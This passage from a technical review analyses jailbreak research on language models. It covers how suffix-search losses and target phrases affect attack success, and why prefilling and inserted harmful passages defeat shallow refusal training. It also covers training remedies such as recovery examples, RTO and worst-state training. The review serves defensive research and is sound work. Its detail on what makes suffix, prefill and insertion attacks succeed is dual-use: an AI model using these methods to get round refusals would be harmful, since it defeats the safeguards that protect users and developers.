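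The reversal may also be noise, because Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the ten-request searches from only seven starting points. Another variant, which adds a term for the model's attention to the suffix but leaves the token losses unchanged, showed the same reversal. It was below the standard attack with one request and at about 1.5 times the standard attack's median with ten. So the reversal may have little to do with how clamping treats individual tokens.

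Changing the target had a larger and more consistent effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the first words of answers from a copy of Gemma 3 modified to remove its tendency to refuse. In searches on one request, this raised the median by more than half. In searches on ten requests, targets from such a copy raised it to about 2.9 times the standard attack's median. These tests changed only the target words, not the rule for combining the token losses.

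On this model, the choice of loss mattered much less than the text around the suffix. In another of their results, a hand-written jailbreak prompt from earlier work scored 72% without any search, and adding a searched suffix raised that by at most about 6 points when the search used a single request. A meaningless fixed suffix scored 2%.

The comparison did not include mellowmax, the softmax weighting of Wang and Qi, or position weights on the ordinary loss, so it doesn't contradict the gains reported for them. Those gains come from older models and mostly from tests of how well the attack forces the model to output a given string. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that the gains would be large on a newer model with a stricter measure of success.

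### Why a lower loss usually still helps

Another result in the same paper seems to conflict more directly with the 2024 diagnosis. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, all with the ordinary loss and the same compute limit. They ranked the methods by how low a loss each reached, and again by how often the model gave a harmful answer. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so methods that reached lower losses usually succeeded more often. This is hard to explain if a low loss often hides a bad first token.

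Part of the explanation is that no token's loss can exceed the sum, so a low sum guarantees the first token a minimum probability. If the sum is 2.5, the first token's probability can be as low as 8%. If the sum is below 0.69, every token's probability must be above 50%. A method that makes the sum low enough must therefore also make the first token likely. The problem in *AmpleGCG* arises when the sum is fairly low but still high enough for one token to be unlikely. When the loss is an average, the same value allows a less likely first token in a longer target. An average of 0.2 over twenty tokens gives a sum of 4, which allows a first token with a probability of 2%.

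The two results also come from different comparisons. The correlation is across whole methods, each averaged over 180 runs, that range from very weak to strong. A method that barely lowers the loss will almost never get the model to start the target phrase. *AmpleGCG* compares suffixes within a single search, where many candidates have similar losses and a small difference may come from any position. Loss can therefore distinguish good methods from bad ones but still be a poor predictor of which of two good suffixes will work. Lower-loss suffixes did succeed more often overall in Liao and Sun's data, consistent with the correlation across methods.

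The correlation also does not show that the ordinary loss is the best one to minimise. All 14 methods used it, so the study did not test whether lowering a different loss would work better. Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured success here only on the requests used in the searches, not on new ones.

Evidence from late 2024 is harder to reconcile with the 0.90. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 attack results by hand on four models, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2. As the final loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but answers that broke off or missed the point of the request became more common, and more than 80% of attacks failed at every level of loss. When they supplied the target phrase themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero, the success rate was not much higher. They point out that the first-token problem doesn't explain these failures, because the models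 had written the whole phrase and still didn't give a real answer.

Their labels counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic, and their targets all followed one stock formula. Ben-Tov and Sharif used more varied targets and an automatic judge, which may explain some of the difference. Both findings are compatible with the loss having a limited role. An attack usually fails when the loss on the opening is high, but once the opening is likely, the rest of the answer depends on the model and on the phrase it has just written.

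### Unlikely words that have nothing to do with refusal

Zhu and colleagues also found that a target word can have a high loss because the model would have phrased the answer differently. The stock target begins with "Sure", but Llama 3 tends to open a helpful answer with "Here". When they removed "Sure" from the target and reran the standard attack, the final losses were consistently lower, and the success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

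Any rule that concentrates on the largest loss can focus the search on a word that doesn't matter. Suppose a model is ready to comply but would never begin with "Sure". The maximum then directs the search at that word, although making it likely brings the attacker no closer to an answer. Mellowmax and the softmax weighting do the same to a lesser degree. Position weights don't prevent this either, because they give the most weight to the first word, which is "Sure". The plain sum also rewards making "Sure" more likely, but it gives more credit for progress elsewhere in the phrase.

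The changed target that helped Sitawarin and colleagues so much on Llama 2 was an example of this. The model strongly tended to begin its answers with a space, which the standard target left out. In their tests on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only 6 of 37 successful attacks produced the target string word for word. In the rest, the model used a contraction, agreed in other words or went straight to the content. A loss that requires every token of one phrase counts all of these answers as partial failures.

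Optimizing for wording sometimes helps, though. Wang and Qi found that suffixes trained with softmax weighting carried over better to new requests, and they credit the weighting's emphasis on format words, which vary little between requests. But the answers followed a rigid format, which they expect to suit some tasks badly, such as writing code.

A word can have a high loss because the model is refusing or because it would phrase the answer differently. Comparison with a model that doesn't refuse can separate the two causes. One variant that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested replaces the usual token loss with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the non-refusing copy of Gemma 3 and those of the original. Words that the copy favours and the original avoids then add a lot to the loss, and words that the copy would hardly ever use add almost nothing. This variant, too, raised the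 median score by more than half in searches on a single request.

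## Why ordinary refusal training changes mainly the first tokens

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. It has much less effect on what the model would write after starting a harmful answer, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment. A likely cause is that the training material contains almost no harmful answers that turn into refusals, either because nobody wrote them or because the model rarely produces them. Summing the token losses is probably not the main cause, since the sum counts every position equally, and a different rule for combining the losses can't supply the missing examples.

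### The change at each position

Developers make an aligned model by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. To see where the two differ, Qi and colleagues paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed these answers to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and computed the KL divergence between each model's two versions' next-token probabilities at every position.

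In harmful answers, the divergence between the aligned model's predictions and the base model's was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

A divergence of 0.5 is not negligible. If the model could only refuse or continue, and the base model refused 5% of the time, a divergence of 0.5 would fit an aligned model that refused 38% of the time. But it could equally come from changes in punctuation, because KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the change is related to safety.

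Qi and colleagues also showed how little a model needs to learn to look safe. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, and for the base Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. "I apologize" alone lowered both rates to about 14%. A base model's training text contains plenty of refusals, so the model can already continue one that has been started for it, and refusal training can succeed by changing only the opening words.

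This is close to the limiting case in which training blocks only the first token of a harmful response. A test that lets the model write its own opening can't distinguish this from a deeper change.

Qi and colleagues say refusal training changes mainly the first tokens because of the answers the model trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for continuing one.

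### No gradient once harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a similar result for RLHF mathematically. The model is trained to lower the expected harm of its own responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response. The derivation works out how much each position contributes to the gradient of expected harm:

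1. Let h_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens, if the model writes the rest. Before the first token this is h₀, and after the last token it is the actual harm.
2. Each token changes the expectation by Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. The harm of a response is therefore h₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ. Given the earlier tokens, each Δ_t averages zero, because h_{t−1} is already the average over all possible next tokens.
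3. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the gradient of expected harm is the average of a response's harm times the gradient of its log-probability. Both factors are sums over tokens, so their product contains a term for every pair of positions s and t.
4. The terms with different positions average to zero. If s comes before t, Δ_s is already fixed when the model picks token t, and the gradient of the log-probability of token t averages zero over the possible choices. If s comes after t, Δ_s itself averages zero.
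5. What remains at position t is the covariance between h_t and the gradient of log p(token t), averaged over the texts that could come before it.

The covariance is zero if every next token leaves the expected harm unchanged. Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which the harm score no longer depends on the text. Beyond that position, the gradient of expected harm is zero. Before it, the squared size of the gradient is at most a constant times the average of Δ_t², which Young calls the harm information. If the harm term has a small weight in training, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is limited in the same way. This would explain why the measured divergence is highest at the start.

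An invented example shows the effect of the covariance. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time. After a compliant opening, it turns back 5% of the time and otherwise writes something harmful. The gradient on the score of the compliant opening is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.086. The gradient on the score of turning back is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 in size, or about 0.005, which is 18 times smaller.

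Both gradients shrink as the model improves. When it begins only 1 in 1,000 answers by complying, the gradient on recovering is 100 times smaller than before, and the model has learned almost nothing about how to recover. If the trainer supplied the compliant opening every time, this gradient would be 0.0475, no matter how rarely the model wrote that opening itself.

The gradient in this example is small but not zero, which is the more realistic case. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could always start refusing late in its answer. The gradient can be exactly zero only if the harm score ignores everything after the horizon. That would be true of a judge that looked only for an apology in the first sentence, but not of one that read the whole answer and gave credit for a late refusal.

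The derivation also assumes a fixed harm score, a single prompt and responses sampled from the model being trained. It doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, where each position has a target token and the loss doesn't depend on a harm score. The KL divergence result further assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a real network shares parameters across positions.

Young therefore adds a version with shared parameters, in which training the early positions can also change the later ones. The prediction is that these late changes won't make the model more likely to recover from a harmful opening. To test this, researchers would have to measure the probability of recovery at each position as well as the KL divergence.

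Once the earlier tokens have fully settled whether an answer is harmful, the gradient at later positions is zero, and giving those positions more weight doesn't change it. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, so the estimate at these positions is random noise around zero, which a larger weight would only amplify.

Young's remedy adds a penalty whenever the model, given the harmful beginning of an answer, fails to write a token that typically starts a refusal. These beginnings come from a separate collection, not from the model's own answers. Past the harm horizon, the optimal model under this penalty raises the log-odds of such a token, log(p/(1 − p)), by μγ^(t−1), where μ is the penalty's strength, t is the token's position and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the base model gives these tokens a 1% chance, a penalty of 5 with no discount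 raises it to 60%. With γ = 0.9, the chance at the twentieth token is only 1.9%.

The discount is a position weight, and in this objective it strongly affects how deep the refusal goes, but only because the harmful beginnings create a gradient for it to weight. Young derives the remedy without testing it on a language model, and warns that the required penalty grows when the base model hardly ever recovers. Refusing halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer with some context.

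### Late refusal tokens that are already likely

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because every token of the example refusal contributes to its loss. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base model's ability to continue a refusal. If the model already predicts the later tokens confidently, training on them changes it little.

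They assume that after some position the base model gives every next token of the example a probability above 1 − ε. The derivatives of the softmax probabilities with respect to the scores form a matrix whose squared size is then less than 2ε. If C is a limit on how strongly the scores respond to the model's parameters, it follows that

size of the gradient of log p < C · √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

For tokens with a probability of 99%, the limit on the gradient is 0.14C. The actual gradient is smaller, because the gradient with respect to the desired token's score has magnitude 1 − p, or 0.01. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many training steps with a learning rate low enough to keep the model's total change small. Predictions for later tokens then stay close to the base model's throughout training.

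They also measured the probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions for both kinds of response, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty the proof assumes.

At a probability of 0.5, the bound is 2C, which rules nothing out because no token's gradient can exceed about 1.41C. The average push on a late token's score is 0.5, half of the largest possible value. In a refusal of 100 tokens, the last 95 would account for at least nine tenths of the total push if the token losses are simply added. The measurements therefore don't show that late refusal tokens contribute little.

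Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would work, and they treat the result as support for a softer version of their assumption. A better argument from the same observation is that the average gradient could be close to zero even though no single token is certain. If the base model already gives each wording roughly the frequency it has in the training refusals, one example raises the probability of "help" at the expense of "assist", another does the opposite, and over many examples these effects cancel. We can't tell from average probabilities alone how far this happens.

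Even in this form, the argument explains only part of shallow alignment. Every late token in an ordinary refusal follows the beginning of a refusal, but Qi and colleagues measured the divergence after harmful words. Weighting late refusal tokens more heavily would enlarge their gradients, but it would mostly train the model to finish refusals it can already finish.

The argument does apply to harmful text in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The rejected response can be a harmful answer, and its late tokens are also fairly predictable, so the gradients that should make them less likely may be small. Weighting the loss by token position could usefully enlarge those gradients.

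The maximum and mellowmax would probably make ordinary refusal training even shallower, because they concentrate on the least likely token. Suppose the first refusal token has a probability of 2% and a later one has 50%. Under the sum, the gradient on the first token's score is about twice as large as the gradient on the later one's. Under mellowmax with ω = 1, it is 49 times as large, because mellowmax also multiplies each token's gradient by a weight proportional to 1/p, where p is the token's probability.

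### Signal decay in sequential training

Bach and colleagues attribute refusal training's stronger effect on the first tokens to the way language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. They argue that later tokens get a weaker gradient because their predictions depend on a longer context, which dilutes the signal as it passes through the network. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the last tokens affect only their own terms.

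The argument that learning decays with token position is weak. During training, the whole response is already available, and the network computes the loss at token 200 with the same parameters and number of layers as at token 1. If models generally learned poorly from late tokens, fine-tuning on long programs would teach them only how to begin those programs. If learning did decay with position, a weight that grew with position could compensate.

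Bach and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from trained models, not from the gradients during training. Besides measuring the KL divergence, they count "base-favoured" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. With harmful requests and a supplied opening, they found about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests.

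The interpretation of base-favoured tokens as signs of unfinished training is doubtful. A token is base-favoured when its probability is lower after alignment than before, so a position that training left unchanged would have no such tokens. The most frequent ones were punctuation, formatting and common words, so many of the differences may be stylistic.

Bach and colleagues ran a more informative test during text generation. They lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to how strongly it favoured them, which exaggerates the difference between the aligned and base models. In attacks that supplied the first four tokens of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer, this cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of general ability. Exaggerating the difference would probably not have helped so much unless it already leaned towards refusal, so the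 aligned model seems to keep a weak tendency to refuse for at least a few tokens.

This appears to conflict with Young's prediction that late changes are unrelated to recovery. But four tokens may be too few to determine whether the answer will be harmful, in which case the prediction doesn't yet apply.

Bach and colleagues then built the correction into training. Their method lowers the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens inside harmful answers, while a second term keeps the model close to a teacher made from the aligned and base models. Attack success under prefilling fell in all four models they tested:

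| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method clearly helps, but the improvement doesn't confirm that gradients decay with position. The method trains the model on what to write partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal examples leave out, so we would expect a similar improvement if missing examples were the whole problem.

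### Whether the sum, the data or the sampling is at fault

The most useful test keeps the summed loss and changes only the text. Recovery examples do this with responses that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Qi and colleagues placed refusals up to 100 tokens into harmful answers, and the divergence from the base model rose at the later positions. In a similar comparison by Lyu and colleagues, training on recovery examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by at least three quarters relative to training on ordinary refusals, at every length they tested.

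The refusal tokens in these examples follow harmful text, where the base model doesn't expect them, so their losses are high and their gradients are large. The model therefore learns them under the plain sum, even though they come late in the response. So neither the sum nor the distance from the start can explain why ordinary refusal training doesn't produce deep refusal.

Young writes that deep alignment "requires objective modification, not better optimization or more data". This is reasonable for RLHF, because with more prompts the model would still learn only from its own openings. But Young's remedy also takes harmful beginnings from outside the model's own responses. In supervised fine-tuning, adding recovery examples changes both the data and the objective, because the objective is the loss on those data. Young's disagreement with Qi and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks.

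RLHF changes mainly the first tokens largely because the model trains on answers it samples itself, and these rarely include a recovery from a compliant start. In the invented example, a model that starts to comply once in 1,000 answers and then turns back 5% of the time will produce one recovery in 20,000 answers. A weight of 1,000 on the position where it turns back would restore the average size of the gradient, but most batches of answers would still contain no recovery to reward.

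Which tokens training changes also depends on how the harm score works and where in the response the model decides what to do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment first and then a token that records its decision. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. This supports Young's view that training mainly changes the positions where harm is decided. It is also evidence against a general decay in KL divergence with position, since the peak is not at the first tokens.

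Ordinary refusal training can be shallow and still have a sizeable effect well into a response, even if that effect is too weak to stop a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely training makes each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, its baseline training lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely. Training with a staged curriculum lowered it by 9.0 and made the models more resistant to prefilling.

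### Reasoning models and diffusion models

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that the first token still matters a great deal in two reasoning models from early 2025, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The first token matters this much even though reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them many chances to reconsider.

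Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in ordinary chat models from the same families as the reasoning models. The reasoning models showed a partly similar pattern while reading a harmful request, but it dropped sharply at the first token they wrote. The drop also occurred on harmless requests in one of the two models, so it isn't specific to harm.

Forcing the first token to be "Safety" reduced attack success on a set of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer phrases of up to eight tokens gave no consistent further gain, and the eight-token phrase raised the score for wrongly refusing harmless requests from 13.2 to 38.0 in the smaller model and from 5.2 to 22.4 in the larger one. The newer Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of only 5.8% without any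 forced tokens, so the weakness varies a lot between reasoning models.

The two older models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. The first token therefore doesn't determine whether the model refuses, although changing it has a large effect. If a model is trained on its own answers and nearly all of them start with the same few words, the covariance in Young's formula is close to zero at the first position too, because the model almost never produces the opening that would help. Giving the first token a larger weight would not solve this.

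Training can change a reasoning model's output beyond the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses rewards to train models to reason about safety. It reports that on safety data, the KL divergence from the base model stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stays low. The high divergence shows that the trained model writes differently throughout its responses on safety data, but doesn't by itself show that the model would recover from a harmful opening.

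Diffusion language models start with a response made up entirely of blanks and fill in a few positions at each step, in any order. Researchers can therefore study the order of writing separately from the order of reading. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found that typical refusal words appeared mostly within the first 8% of the steps and the first 2–8% of the positions.

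To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues fixed either a short refusal or a short agreeing phrase at different places in the blank response before the model wrote anything else. The table gives the share of unsafe responses.

| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | Phrase at the start | Phrase three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 60.4% |
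| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

In LLaDA, a phrase fixed in an early step has a large effect even when it sits near the end of the response. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment, because safety depends on what the model writes in its first steps as well as on how the text begins. The evidence from Dream is weaker, since a phrase placed three quarters of the way through the response changed the result by only a few points. Both models were most sensitive to phrases at the start of the response.

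In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was at some point the model's top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The models kept such a word in only 4% and 2% of these cases. In the rest, other words replaced it before the position was filled.

A diffusion model predicts the blanks from the whole partly written response, including later text. A signal that weakens from left to right is therefore unlikely to explain why its first positions matter. The wording of refusals is a simpler explanation, since 97% of LLaDA's safe answers to ordinary harmful requests followed the same apologetic pattern, usually at the start.

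## Training a model to refuse from any point in a response

Developers can train a model to refuse later in a response by supplying the harmful beginnings that it no longer writes itself and computing the refusal loss from there. This loss is combined both over the tokens of the refusal and over the points where the refusal could start. These methods all add up the token losses in the ordinary way, but they combine the starting points differently. Researchers have tried averaging over random starting points, summing over every position, and using only the worst of several candidates. Averaging and summing both greatly reduced attack success. Summing reduced it further in the one direct comparison, but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The only test of the worst-case method also changed something else, so the method's own effect is unclear.

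### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues build each recovery example from a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The harmful tokens are only context and don't enter the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The loss for one starting point is

L_k = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

For half of the draws, k is 0, which is ordinary refusal training. For the other half, k is a random number from 1 to 100. Over many draws, the average loss is

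½ · L₀ + (1/200) · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₀₀)

This is a position-weighted sum, with weights that depend on where the refusal starts. The beginning of the answer gets 100 times the weight of any single later point, while ordinary refusal training puts all of the weight on the beginning.

Qi and colleagues used 256 of these examples to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, which could already refuse ordinary harmful requests. To keep its other behaviour stable, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The harmless part made up 80% of the loss. The table shows attack success before and after this training. AdvBench, HEx-PHI and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

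| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffix attack, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

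The success rate of prefilling attacks fell by more than 90% at every prefill length. The suffix attack still worked on nearly one request in five, perhaps because a suffix changes the request itself and the training examples used plain requests. General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

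The effect extends past the 100 tokens used in training, but it weakens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused in at most 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this an arms race, since an attacker can always supply more text than the training covered.

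*INSEP* (2026) varies the wording of the harmful beginning instead of its length. It draws one of 86 agreeable openings for each harmful request at every training step, and tests the model on openings outside that pool.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a defence aimed at hostile prompts, not at prefilling. The defence still lowered the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama 3 8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%. Some models may therefore need training on harmful openings. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling still works reliably on a wide range of recent open-weight models, so either their developers haven't trained them on harmful openings or that training wasn't enough.

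### A refusal at every position

Ordinary chat models very rarely start refusing after the first few tokens of a response. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to 800 attack queries. The model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and after that only twice.

A recovery example trains one switch to refusal at a time, so any given position in a long answer seldom comes up. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO), trains the switch at every position at once. It runs through a complete harmful answer of n tokens and, at each point, trains the model to write "sorry" next:

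L_RTO = −log p(sorry | x) − log p(sorry | x, h₁) − … − log p(sorry | x, h₁ … hₙ₋₁)

This takes little extra computation, because a model in training computes predictions for all positions of a text in one pass. The full method adds RTO to the loss on recovery examples, in which the refusal can start anywhere in the harmful answer.

RTO is a sum, so long harmful answers count more than short ones. A 300-token answer contributes 300 terms that all train the model to output the same word, while a 30-token refusal contributes 30 terms. For their two smaller models, Yuan and colleagues applied a "dropout rate" of 95% to this word. This presumably means training skipped a random 95% of the positions, which on average equals giving each position a weight of 0.05.

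They trained base versions of Llama 3 and of Mistral, another family of open models, on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. The comparison models were trained on 6,000 ordinary refusals instead of these paired answers. People judged the models' answers under six attacks. Average attack success fell from 70.6% to 8.8% for Llama 3 70B and from 77.1% to 12.6% for the larger Mistral model. (The paper's text gives 79.1% and 8.7% for Mistral, which match its table only if one of the six attacks is left out.) The suffix attack took too much compute to run on the large models. On the small models, its success fell from 32% to 2% for Llama 3 8B and from 50% to 16% for Mistral 7B.

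Average scores on three helpfulness tests hardly changed for the two large models. When Yuan and colleagues applied the method to the official chat version of Llama 3 70B, attack success fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, but average helpfulness also fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

They also trained Llama 3 70B with each part of the method separately, and with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers. The table shows attack success.

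| Training | Average of six attacks | Text-completion attack | Code-completion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Recovery examples | 47.3% | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| RTO | 14.6% | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Recovery examples and RTO | 8.8% | 4.0% | 21.5% |

DPO also trains on whole harmful answers, but never on a refusal that starts partway through one, and it helped much less than RTO. Including harmful text in the training data is therefore not enough by itself. Recovery examples worked well against the text-completion attack but did not help against the code-completion attack, in which the harmful content appears only late in the answer. RTO helped against both.

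RTO covers every position in a harmful answer, but it also puts far more total weight on refusing, because each answer contributes hundreds of loss terms. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare RTO with recovery examples whose weight had been raised to match, so we can't tell how much of its effect comes from the coverage and how much from the added weight.

A late refusal is of little use if it comes after the harmful details. This could happen with RTO, where 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token. Yuan and colleagues rescored the results for the full method, counting any harmful step or piece of information as a success for the attacker. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model rarely gave harmful details before refusing.

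### Training on the worst starting point

An average over starting points can hide a weak one. Suppose model P refuses with a probability of 99% from three starting points and 60% from a fourth, while model Q refuses with a probability of 85% from all four. (These numbers are invented.)

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Maximum loss | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Attacker's chance at a random starting point | 10.75% | 15% |
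| Attacker's chance at the best starting point | 40% | 15% |

P has the better average and Q the better maximum. An attacker can try prefills of several lengths, so the maximum seems the better measure of safety here. The case for the maximum is stronger than in suffix attacks, where the worst-predicted token may have nothing to do with refusal.

Lyu and colleagues train on something close to this maximum. The attack they have in mind inserts a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and lets the model continue. For each training example, they place such a passage at 32 random points in a refusal and give each resulting state a score:

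score = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the likeliest stock refusal

Both averages are per token, and the stock refusal is the most likely of four options. The state with the highest score is the one from which the model most favours continuing the harmful text. The model then trains to write the full refusal from that state alone, with no weight on the other 31 states. The state is selected again at each step, so the weight moves elsewhere once the model has learned to recover from a particular state.

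This differs a little from taking the maximum of the training loss. The score also depends on how likely the model is to continue the harmful text, so the chosen state may not be the one with the largest refusal loss. The search also takes a lot of compute. Each training example requires 160 scores before the training step, because one harmful continuation and four refusals must be scored in each of 32 states.

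Lyu and colleagues compared this with recovery examples that always start 50 tokens into a harmful answer. The table gives attack success for the shortest and longest harmful texts they tested.

| Model and length of harmful text | Inserted in a refusal: recovery examples | Inserted in a refusal: worst state | Prefilled: recovery examples | Prefilled: worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 25 tokens | 18.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
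| Llama 2 7B, 100 tokens | 34.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 tokens | 18.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tokens | 35.3% | 10.4% | 29.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 25 tokens | 13.2% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 100 tokens | 24.8% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Worst-state training was far better against inserted passages on all three models. Against prefilling, it was slightly worse on Llama 2, though the difference was mostly smaller than the variation between runs. It was clearly worse on Gemma 2 at every prefill length, but on Llama 3.1 it did better against the longer prefills.

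The losses on prefilling may occur because the model never trains on a plain prefilled answer. In all 32 states, as Lyu and colleagues define them, at least one token of the refusal comes before the harmful passage. Given that, the results on the two Llama models are surprisingly good.

The comparison can't show whether the maximum is better than the average, because the two methods differ both in where the harmful text sits and in how they choose the state. The natural test would be to train on one of the 32 states picked at random, but Lyu and colleagues don't report one. Much of the gain on inserted passages may come from training on them. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained with RTO, which doesn't search for the worst state, stayed safe on every request in one test of this kind.

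Worst-state training also lowered the suffix attack's success rate on Llama 2 to 2.5%, from 34.5% for the original chat model. There is no equivalent figure for training on recovery examples. In the tests with inserted and prefilled text, Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. This rule counts nonsense as a successful attack and a refusal followed by harmful advice as a failed one. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the content instead, so the two sets of prefilling results aren't comparable.

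### Deeper refusal with an ordinary preference loss

Training can also suppress harmful text late in a response without any recovery examples. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* raised suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. It kept the standard DPO loss, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer.

The method first sorts the training pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the untrained model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training goes through the pairs in three stages, from easy to hard, and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model, the fixed copy against which DPO measures change.

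Ordering the training pairs from easy to hard had little effect by itself. Averaged over Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, prefilling attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time after standard DPO and 40.8% after training on the same pairs in that order. Training in three stages with new reference models, but with random order within each stage, lowered the rate to 34.9%, and the full method lowered it to 22.6%.

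The new reference models probably matter because the DPO gradient from a pair shrinks as the model comes to prefer the safe answer more strongly than the reference does. Replacing the reference resets this difference to zero, so the next stage starts with a strong gradient again and the model can move much further from where it began.

The suppression figures fit this explanation. Total suppression rose about threefold over the first 128 positions and 2.7-fold at positions 20 to 100, so the later positions' share of the change did not grow. The staged training, using the plain sum of token log-probabilities, increased suppression everywhere, which also made refusal deeper.

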